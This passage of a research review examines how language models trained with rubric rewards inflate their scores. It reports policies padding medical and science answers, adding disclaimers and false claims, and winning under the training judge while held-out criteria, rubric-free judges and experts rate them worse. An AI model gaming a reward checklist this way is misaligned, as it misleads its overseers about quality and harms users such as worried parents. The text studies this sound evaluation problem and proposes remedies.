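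The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it. Among 432 prompts where both methods produced a winner by majority vote, they agreed on only 27.8%. On 304 of these prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and the base model won without it. The same three models judged both ways, so a difference in judges can't explain the reversal.

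| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** |

Each of the three judge models chose the base model on 68% to 73% of prompts. In a comparison of all four runs with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger training judge thus reduced these declines by more than half in both fields, but even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with the strong judge, beat its base model only 37.6% of the time.

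### Criteria that reward content

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the content of the criteria. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms, a specific fact or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

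During the strong medical run, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before. The share for criteria that required checking for errors also rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, although the rubric-free ratings for factual correctness fell. A judge with a long checklist may look less hard for mistakes, or may look for the wrong ones because of the checklist.

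Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to the number of these criteria satisfied (−0.01). The longer answers had more errors mostly because they made more claims.

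The researchers warn that these correlations don't establish that presence-heavy rubrics cause the decline. Padding and rubric scores rise together over training, and something else in the setup could cause both. They propose changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults to see whether the decline goes away.

### Changing the reward

Five months later, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Eat Your Precision*. They used the same base model, rubric collection and instructions for rubric-free judging, but a newer training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and GPT-5.4 alone for the comparisons. They reproduced the reversal. With the standard rubric reward, the trained policy beat the base model on 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts, close to the earlier 37.6% for science.

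The medical result is much worse than before, and the length and repetition of the answers may explain why. They averaged 9,195 characters, near the most that the limit of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows. In one example, the policy answers a question about allergies and coughing, signs off as "Qwen", and then answers it again several times.

A science example shows subtler damage. The policy has to find the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle, and it correctly gets $2\pi$. It then adds a verification step in which it wrongly calls the force conservative, which would make the work zero, and tries to explain away the contradiction. The response would still get full marks under a rubric that requires the right method and result.

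Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria hardly helped. The win rate went from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test set and from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench prompts. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, gave a win rate of 4.3% on the medical set. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, that absence-based criteria just have too little weight. One reason these changes helped so little may be that when every answer in a GRPO group is padded, all of them fail the criterion against padding, so it has no effect on the update.

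Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward that measures padding by degree. It splits an answer into sentences and calculates precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to satisfy the rubric. In its simplest form, the reward combines this with the rubric score $R$:

$$
r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}
$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.36 and a precision of 0.25 gets a reward of about 0.30. A more focused answer that covers less, with a rubric score of 0.33 and a precision of 0.53, gets about 0.41. Policies trained on this reward wrote answers of about 3,500 characters and beat the base model on 68.0% of medical prompts.

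This supports the view that the standard reward fails because it does not penalize extra content. It is weaker evidence that the answers are better for patients, because the new reward and the rubric-free judge's instructions both penalize unnecessary content and false claims. The policy may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

### What the judge's instructions decide

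A judge without a rubric still has instructions. In theirs, Mahmoud and colleagues make conciseness one of the five dimensions and also mention padding under relevance. They tell the judge to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The factual scale also counts false claims instead of measuring the share of claims that are false. One or two false claims earn a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1. If the base model makes 20 claims and one is false, it earns a 5. A policy that writes 2.8 times as much at the same accuracy makes about three false claims and earns a 3. The scale is defensible, because three false claims may well leave a patient worse off than one. But the fall in factual correctness doesn't show that the policy became less accurate per claim, and the correlations suggest that it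 mostly did not.

Without such instructions, judges tend not to penalize excess length. *Autorubric* tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 chatbot conversations, with one question asking whether the answer was too short, too long or about right. The judge caught two of the 14 answers with a reference label of "too long".

Ryu and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the judge's instructions. They repeated some of the medical comparisons between the same policies with a judge prompt from an earlier paper on rubric training.

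| Reward used in training | Average length in characters | Beats base, original prompt | Beats base, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric reward | 9,195 | 3.1% | not tested |
| Rubric plus precision criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| Rubric plus a direct judgment of each sentence | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| Rubric plus the precision measure described above | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |

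One policy went from losing about four comparisons in five to winning almost nine in ten when the prompt changed. Its answers were nearly three times as long as the base model's and longer than those of the policy that lost 78.4% of its comparisons in the original experiment. Ryu and colleagues take the results as a sign that their method is robust, because it wins under both prompts. But the table is a serious warning about the original finding. Ryu and colleagues left out the standard reward because it had done so badly under the first prompt, so nobody has shown that the base model would still win under the second.

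A rubric-free judge has no reference answer and may accept confident false statements. This probably understates the base model's lead, because the trained policy makes many more claims and so has more errors that a judge could miss. A judge that is too strict about length would exaggerate that lead. We can't tell from the existing data which effect is larger. It would help to compare answers of similar length, or to have specialists decide for themselves whether the extra material is useful.

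Another limitation is that Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination of field and judge only once, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. The larger policies and the later replication make a fluke unlikely, but all of these policies belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Gupta and Joshi found Qwen models across the field, in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy. The reversal was also much weaker when the panel judged answers to HealthBench prompts, which led to shorter answers.

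### A cheap second opinion

Most developers can't run three frontier models at every checkpoint, but they can have one other model grade a few answers at the end. *Autorubric* did this for a small training run on instructions with several requirements, using an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash was the training judge and cost about $12 in total. It also scored the answers to the 81 validation prompts, on which the best checkpoint gained 3.9 points.

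For the second opinion, the developers had the base model and the trained policy write new answers to the same prompts. GPT-5.4-mini graded the 162 answers, giving roughly 1,200 marks.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, original answers | GPT-5.4-mini, new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Trained policy | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| p-value | 0.032 | 0.243 |
| Perfect scores, base → trained | 21 → 30 | 25 → 26 |

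The gain shrank by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant. The developers call the result inconclusive because both the judge and the answers had changed. They had also picked the best of ten checkpoints by its score on these prompts, so part of the original gain was probably luck that new answers would not repeat, even with the same judge.

Saving the original answers and having both judges grade them would isolate the effect of the judge. Having both judges grade the new answers as well would show how much of the gain came from lucky answers and from picking the best checkpoint. All this grading would take very little compute compared with training.

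The sample was also too small. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the size GPT-5.4-mini measured requires about 460 prompts. Even the larger original effect requires about 115. With 81 prompts, a nonsignificant result from the second judge is weak evidence that the first was wrong.

A second check in *Autorubric* tested a larger effect. The developers used rubric feedback from Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the instructions that another model followed when reviewing scientific papers, rather than train a model. Gemini's scores for the reviews rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for reviews written with an expert's instructions. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new reviews, the scores rose from 0.58 to 0.74, below the expert version's 0.78. Both judges found a clear improvement, but GPT-5.4-mini found less than half the gain that Gemini did. Part of the difference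 may again be because the two judges graded different reviews.

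## Grading on criteria kept out of training

A stronger judge with the same checklist can find false marks, but it can't measure anything the checklist leaves out. For that, an evaluator needs criteria that never entered the reward. The evaluator can reserve some criteria from each training rubric, have other people write new rubrics, or choose criteria of a different kind, such as ones that test for a clear decision instead of broad coverage. For the five-week-old with a fever, the evaluator could hold back the item on warning signs, ask a pediatrician for a new list, or check only whether a worried parent would know at once what to do.

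### Reserving part of each rubric

The easiest method is to split the criteria in every rubric at random, train on one half, and grade on both. The halves have the same author and style and, on average, the same difficulty. If the score rises more on the trained half than on the reserved half, the difference estimates how much of the gain depends on which criteria were used in the reward.

Repetition within a rubric makes this estimate too low. Suppose that 8 of 20 criteria form four pairs of paraphrases. In a random half split, a reserved criterion from one of these pairs has its paraphrase in training with probability 10/19, so about 21% of the reserved criteria repeat a trained one. If training raised the score on the trained criteria by 20 points and taught the policy nothing else, the score on the reserved criteria would still rise by about 4 points.

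*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tagged 11.3% of the criteria in its medical training rubrics as duplicates for one experiment. Duplicates split between training and held-out sets can hide overfitting, but copies with reversed signs can exaggerate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that wrote new criteria during training. For one clip, it copied two existing criteria word for word and reversed their signs, so the reward credited and penalized the same content. If a split put the originals in training and held out the copies, a policy that had learned the originals would fail the copies and look overfitted.

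The remedy is to group criteria by meaning before splitting, then assign each whole group to one side. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to cluster criteria that express the same proposition, in order to find the points on which three rubric-writing models agreed. The same clusters could guide a split. *Rubric Dropout*, which omits random criteria during training, works better when it omits related criteria together, which is consistent with the idea that related criteria can stand in for one another. The case for grouped splits in evaluation still rests on this reasoning and the arithmetic above, not on an experiment.

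Grouping won't catch every overlap. Two medical experts reviewed a sample of the rubrics by Zhu and colleagues after clustering and the removal of exact duplicates. One judged 4% of the criteria redundant, and the other 10%. They agreed only modestly about which criteria were redundant, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The groups also have to span prompts. Advice to see a doctor appears in rubrics for many different complaints, and safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. If an evaluator reserves that criterion for the feverish baby but leaves it in the rubrics for a thousand other patients, the policy will learn it anyway. A clean test would remove the criterion from every training rubric, but then the policy would get no reward for the behavior, which would be a bad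 way to train a medical model that people will use. Reserving criteria is therefore better suited to experiments on a training method than to checking a finished product.

Even a perfectly grouped split misses whatever the rubric's original author overlooked. For example, no split of the fever rubric would reveal that the emergency referral is in the eighth paragraph.

### Physicians' criteria and the effect of length

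HealthBench provides medical criteria written by other authors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it. It has 48,562 unique criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most are specific to one conversation. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum, and criteria for harmful or unwanted content subtract points.

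Mahmoud and colleagues graded their two medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and finished at 31.6. On the original kind of rubric, the reference panel's score for the weak run also leveled off, around step 250, and was lower by step 450. Both sets of criteria, one written by language models and one by doctors, suggest that the weak run went on too long. The HealthBench drop is small and comes from a single training run, but every score after step 200 was below the peak.

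The final weak-judge policy still scores 6.3 points above the base model on HealthBench, but HealthBench may overstate the improvement. In the strong run, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. Yet when the reference panel compared that policy's answers with the base model's without a rubric, it preferred the base model's on 407 of 718 HealthBench prompts (57%). The doctors' criteria in HealthBench mostly reward an answer for containing things, though less heavily than the training rubrics do. By the researchers' classification, these presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, compared with 90.2% in the training rubrics.

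Longer answers have more chances to contain them. For this reason OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, as it explains in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on the safety and abilities of two new models. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the relation between length and score. The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - k\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

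where $S$ is the original score, $L$ the average length in characters and $k$ the number of points that 500 extra characters typically bring. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

| Version of the benchmark | Points per 500 characters ($k$) |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' own use | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus, described below | 0.20 |

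The adjustment can change a comparison considerably. From GPT-5.5 Instant to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the original HealthBench score rose by 1.2 points, from 50.9 to 52.1. The adjusted score rose more, by 3.6 points, because the newer model's answers were about 400 characters shorter.

OpenAI's length adjustment would remove most of the gain from the strong run by Mahmoud and colleagues. The policy gained 9.6 points, but its answers to HealthBench prompts grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, which accounts for 8.2 points by OpenAI's formula and leaves 1.4. That is probably too harsh, because OpenAI estimated $k$ from much stronger models, whose extra sentences may earn more points than those of a 7-billion-parameter model. The formula also can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Still, an evaluator who reports the unadjusted score should at least report the answer length next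 to it.

### One benchmark, two opposite results

HealthBench has a second, much smaller set of 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote for situations that recur across many conversations. They cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, asking for missing context and expressing uncertainty. Each conversation uses only those that apply.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grades the same policies on both sets of criteria. In the paper, coverage is the score on the conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria. The paper trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, is the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company, does the main evaluation.

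Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave appropriateness scores of 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1, so bad luck in one run can't explain the fall. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test prompt, similar to the invented fever case, reads only "My baby has a fever." The first of its two consensus criteria requires suitable urgency without alarm, and a referral that isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both criteria as unmet.

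Other judges saw the same reversal, though its size varied.

| Judge | Coverage, before → after | Appropriateness, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite, related to the training judge | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | not reported | 33.7 → 14.4 |

The gain in coverage was three times as large under Doubao-lite as under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the loss in appropriateness was less than a third as large. An evaluator who used only a model related to the training judge would have seen a large success with a modest side effect. The absolute scores depend too much on the judge to be very informative on their own, but appropriateness fell under all three judges.

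DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect stand-in for a physician. On 29,511 marks for which HealthBench has physicians' labels, it reached a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician and 0.71 for GPT-4.1. It matched the physicians on emergency referrals but scored 0.45 against their 0.57 on complex responses. The researchers tested the model on HealthBench's own answers, so its accuracy on answers of more than 10,000 characters is unknown.

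### Unseen criteria that reward the same thing

The policy was trained on RubricHub's rubrics, which language models wrote. Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria used for grading, and neither set was used in the reward, so both scores are held-out results by the usual standard. Someone who reported only the coverage score could truthfully have claimed an improvement on unseen criteria written by physicians.

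The researchers describe coverage as the proxy that training optimizes, but strictly speaking, training optimized a different rubric that rewards similar things. Held-out criteria therefore need to measure something the training rubric doesn't, even if they are new or written by experts.

A criterion such as "mentions dehydration" has a simple property. If the judge marks correctly, adding text to an answer can't turn a pass into a fail. Writing $y \oplus z$ for the answer $y$ with extra text $z$ added, this means

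$$c(y \oplus z) \geq c(y)$$

for any $z$. A sum of such criteria with positive weights has the same property. A policy that learns to add material will therefore tend to score higher on every rubric of this kind, whoever wrote it. By contrast, an answer that passes a criterion against burying the referral can fail it after gaining six paragraphs on thermometers.

OpenAI's length adjustments fit this account. An extra 500 characters typically adds 2.99 points to the full HealthBench score but only 0.20 to the score on the consensus criteria. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, because the OpenAI models in that report already score about 95 on the consensus set. Measuring how much a held-out score rises with length would be an easy way to check a new rubric before relying on it.

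Overlap between the training and test conversations probably doesn't explain the higher coverage, since the consensus score comes from conversations in the same benchmark. The researchers explicitly report no overlap only for the data in their supervised control, described below. Zhu and colleagues separately searched for near-duplicates between HealthBench Hard and their training set, which included 1,033 medical prompts from RubricHub, and found none.

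Developers can also change the kind of criterion by having a program check the answers. In *Autorubric*, a policy trained on expert-written rubrics for following instructions improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet. The developers then tested it on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions. Scores held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction, and punctuation rose the most, by 4.5 percentage points. No judge could have inflated that gain, but it concerns the same surface features that improved most on the rubrics.

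### Length, drift and training data

The trained policy wrote nearly four times as much as the base model, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested this and others by changing one part of the training at a time. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, averaged over three seeds.

| Training on the medical rubrics | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
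|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, token limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
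| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Halving the token limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about 1 point. The researchers conclude that the problem shows up through length but isn't caused by it. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's. In their medical experiments, every policy whose answers averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 40, and most of those averaging over 9,000 scored below 40. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the policy trained on one overall rating wrote almost as much as the standard one and scored 10.7 points higher.

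A KL penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the base model reduced the gain in coverage without improving appropriateness. Raising the penalty to 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness, but coverage ended only 1.8 points above the base model, so the policy avoided overfitting mainly because it had learned little.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting items and duplicates to zero, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at 25.3. Like the similar attempt by Ryu and colleagues, this suggests that reweighting does little.

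To test whether RubricHub's data were at fault, the researchers trained the same model to imitate answers released with the dataset, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six samples. This supervised fine-tuning raised appropriateness to 66.3, well above the base model, and the HealthBench score from 26.1 to 35.1. So the rubrics were useful for choosing good answers from a small sample, even though a policy that optimized against them did badly. But the two training runs differed in more than how they used the rubrics, because the supervised model learned from answers it hadn't written and from prompts in all four of the study's fields. It also did worse on some multiple-choice tests, including a 12-point drop in GPQA-Diamond accuracy with the 8B model.

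### Changing only how the criteria combine

The researchers' own explanation is the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed emergency with easy points elsewhere. Their method, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_{k} \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_{k} \tilde{w}_k}$$

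where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde{w}_k$ their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. In practice the judge reads a description of the group and gives a single verdict.

When a group's weight is earned only by meeting all its criteria, the value of meeting an easy one depends on how often the policy meets the rest. Suppose a group has four criteria, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then earns the group's weight only one time in eight. If the policy instead meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth earns the weight about 73% of the time. The reward therefore favors finishing a nearly complete group over meeting criteria scattered across groups.

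ProRubric also rewrites the criteria and adds a failure clause to each group, such as a rule that delaying urgent care voids the group. To isolate the effect of combining criteria differently, the researchers trained a policy on groups that kept every criterion word for word. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. It reached 36.7 for a policy trained on a single rating of the whole original checklist, the variant that had also done best for Gunjal and colleagues. Coverage rose in both cases. With Qwen3-8B, grouping the original criteria recovered 11.4 points and the single rating recovered 18.1.

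These effects are substantial for a change that leaves the criteria alone, but they recover only 32% and 38% of the loss in the smaller model. ProRubric remains 17 points below the base model on appropriateness. One reason is that the group scores are still added together, so an answer to the patient in the car accident could fail the entire emergency group and still earn about three quarters of the points.

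Adding a missing requirement also helped. The researchers appended one general criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They gave it the weight of an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the new total. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum and to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall. The researchers sensibly kept the criterion out of their method, since it overlaps so much with the consensus criteria that, with it included, those criteria no longer measure something the reward leaves out.

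### Where the result changes with the field

The medical result doesn't fully carry over to other fields. The researchers trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade their answers to 200 prompts per field. The four general criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's context, includes only helpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

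They also had judges compare answers without a rubric, using 100 pairs for each of three seeds. They told the judges to prioritize answering the question, followed by fit to the user, accuracy and concision. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the percentages exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order.

| Field | Change on the four general criteria | Base model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
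|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the base model. This agrees with the fall on the consensus criteria and with the rubric-free result of Mahmoud and colleagues, who used different judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less decisive than the percentage suggests. It chose the base model in 136 pairs and the trained policy in 71, and had no stable preference in the other 93. Its preference also varied a lot between seeds. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions that can be scored without a judge, also fell slightly, from 65.2% to 62.6%.

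In science, the two judges disagree. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs and the base model in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained policy in 15 and the base model in 151. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the general criteria one at a time, it too rated the trained policy's answers as less focused. At most 1% of the answers it preferred passed the criterion against unnecessary material, compared with 35 to 42% of the base model's answers.

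The two judges seem to disagree because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives completeness more weight relative to length than GPT-5.6-luna does. The science answers covered more of the relevant material, with their score rising from 51.8 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with its own rubrics. Someone surveying a research field may well want the longer answer, so a lower score on criteria for focus doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer. Scientists would have to determine which judge's grades better match what readers need.

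The same conflict was milder in dialogue, where most of the drop came from the criterion against unnecessary material. On writing tasks, every measure improved. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that writing policies may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it.

The kind of rubric may matter as much as the subject. Science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while those in the other fields had 27 to 32 positively weighted ones. An answer can meet many medical criteria by naming something, whereas a science criterion may require a full derivation. A test with edited answers, run before training, suggests that merely naming items raises scores most in medicine. But four fields are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

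The effect of changing how the criteria combine also varied by domain. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered most of the loss, and so did rating the checklist as a whole. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Even in medicine, the two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the base model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy in about two thirds of its decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose the base model in four fifths of its own.

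### Checking the independent rubric

Held-out rubrics need checking too, and the source-blind study by Zhu and colleagues shows one way to check them. They first built rubrics by asking GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each write 20 to 30 criteria per question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then removed faulty criteria and grouped the rest by meaning, and only points that all three models had proposed were kept.

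The researchers tested whether these consensus rubrics were better than rubrics from a single model. They drew 24 medical questions at random, of which 17 were usable. For each, they prepared two anonymous lists of eight criteria, one from each source. They matched the lists by how many criteria the reference answer satisfied, so the experts wouldn't be comparing an easy list with a hard one. Two medical experts rated all 272 criteria without knowing their source or seeing each other's ratings.

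| Share of criteria that pass | Expert A, single model → consensus | Expert B, single model → consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Medically valid | 98.5% → 100% | 98.5% → 100% |
| Makes only one requirement | 88.2% → 83.1% | 89.0% → 86.0% |
| Clinically relevant | 86.8% → 99.3% | 86.0% → 99.3% |
| Not redundant | 97.8% → 95.6% | 93.4% → 90.4% |
| Passes on all four | 76.5% → 79.4% | 72.8% → 78.7% |

Both experts found 135 of the 136 consensus criteria relevant, compared with 118 and 117 from single models. Relevance is the only property with a clear difference. For the other three, and for all four together, the confidence intervals include zero. Blinding makes the result more credible because the experts couldn't favor the method under study. They gave the same verdict on relevance for 93% of criteria, but their kappa was a moderate 0.48 because two raters will often agree by chance when almost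 everything passes.

The experts judged each criterion on the list, but nobody asked them what the list had left out. This gap matters for held-out rubrics because eight valid and relevant criteria about a feverish baby could still omit the need for emergency care. Requiring agreement among three models may make such omissions more common, since it discards a good criterion that only one model produced. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An expert could write down the essentials of a good answer before seeing either list, and the evaluator could then count how many each list contains.

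Good ratings for individual criteria also don't guarantee that training on them will go well. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the consensus rubrics with ordinary yes-or-no marks, which raised its HealthBench Hard score from 6.3 to 32.7. Rubrics from a single model raised it to at most 26.0. But training on the consensus rubrics also cut accuracy on IFEval, the program-checked test of following instructions, from 87.3% to 45.3%, while accuracy stayed above 80% with single-model rubrics. With the full method, which penalizes wrong statements and directly compares answers whose scores tie, IFEval accuracy recovered to 74.7%.

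The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a separate run of the full method with Qwen3-32B had a similar pattern within medicine. The score on HealthBench Hard rose from 9.5 to 33.2, while accuracy fell on three of five medical question sets, including from 22.4% to 17.6% on the difficult MedXpertQA. OpenAI also found that length adds more points on HealthBench Hard than on the other versions of HealthBench, and the official scoring that Zhu and colleagues used doesn't adjust for length.

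## How to run a blinded expert comparison

Experts can help settle disagreements between language-model judges, like the one over the science answers, and they may notice faults that no rubric lists. Blinding keeps their opinions of the models from influencing their verdicts.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by a human professional on 220 tasks. Each expert read the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. With a few additions, the same design works for comparing a trained policy with its base model.

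### Prompts, answers and sides

The prompts should be new to the whole project, so the developers should exclude any they used to choose checkpoints or settings. They should also fix the model, the number of comparisons and the analysis before any expert sees an answer. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans and ran their expert study only once, at the end, because it was expensive. Because the study came last, they couldn't use its results to tune the model to the experts' taste.

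Both models then answer every prompt under the same settings. The developers should keep every answer, including any that stop mid-sentence or repeat themselves, because those faults may be the training effect the study is meant to detect.

A third set of answers helps show how much of the trained policy's advantage comes from length. The developers ask the base model to write about as much as the policy does, and experts compare the policy with this control too. Suppose the policy wins 66% of comparisons with the ordinary base model but only 51% with the longer one. Most of its advantage then comes from writing longer answers, which the base model could have done on request. If it wins 66% of both, length is a poor explanation. The control roughly doubles the number of comparisons, and it can mislead if the base model pads its answers more clumsily than the policy does.

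Goel and colleagues instead limited length during training by reducing the policy's reward when a plan exceeded 750 words. The base model already stayed within that limit almost every time. The penalty therefore removes most of the difference in length, but the result applies only to a policy trained with such a limit.

Next, the developers remove names and other identifying marks and randomize which answer appears on the left. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (*CLR-voyance*, 2026) did this when four physicians compared their hospital model with three others. The researchers removed the model names from both the screen and the data behind the web page. They also recorded which side each answer appeared on, to check whether the physicians favored one side. Two orthopedic surgeons chose the left-hand answer 52.5% of the time and two family doctors 54.8%, and neither figure differs significantly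 from 50%.

### What the experts know and what they are asked

The experts should work in the relevant field and should not have written or seen the training rubric. In the fever case, a pediatrician who hasn't seen the rubric would probably ask whether the parent will leave for the hospital now. After reading it, the same pediatrician might prefer the long answer because it covers warning signs and thermometer technique. The comparison would then just regrade the answers on the same criteria with a better judge.

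The rubric can also influence raters indirectly. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar and colleagues showed physicians an AI-written reference answer next to the two candidates. The same model wrote the reference and the rubrics, so a physician who checked each candidate against the reference was partly applying the training standard. The order of tasks could matter too, because the same physicians edited rubrics in another round. The paper's main text puts the blinded comparison before that round, but the appendix puts it after.

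For the same reason, experts should give their overall preference before rating individual dimensions. An expert who has just rated two answers for completeness, soundness and clarity is likely to base the overall verdict on those qualities, and may give less weight to a fault that fits none of them. Goel and colleagues instead had experts compare plans on five dimensions, including whether a plan met all the requirements and was feasible, before giving overall scores. Those two dimensions closely resemble general guidelines that the training judge had applied. But the experts saw the specific rubric items only after scoring, and were told not to change their earlier ratings.

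In *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026), physicians compared two versions of a medical agent on eight dimensions. Several of these, such as how completely the agent gathered information, overlap with the training reward. Ratings on these dimensions help explain why an expert prefers one version, but they are less independent of the reward than the preference itself.

The overall question should describe a practical choice, such as "Which answer would you rather this parent received?" Small additions to the wording can bias the result. Nagar and colleagues told raters to look for "nuances like missing lab values", which draws attention to omissions and so favors the answer that includes more. An instruction to watch for needless tests would have had the opposite effect.

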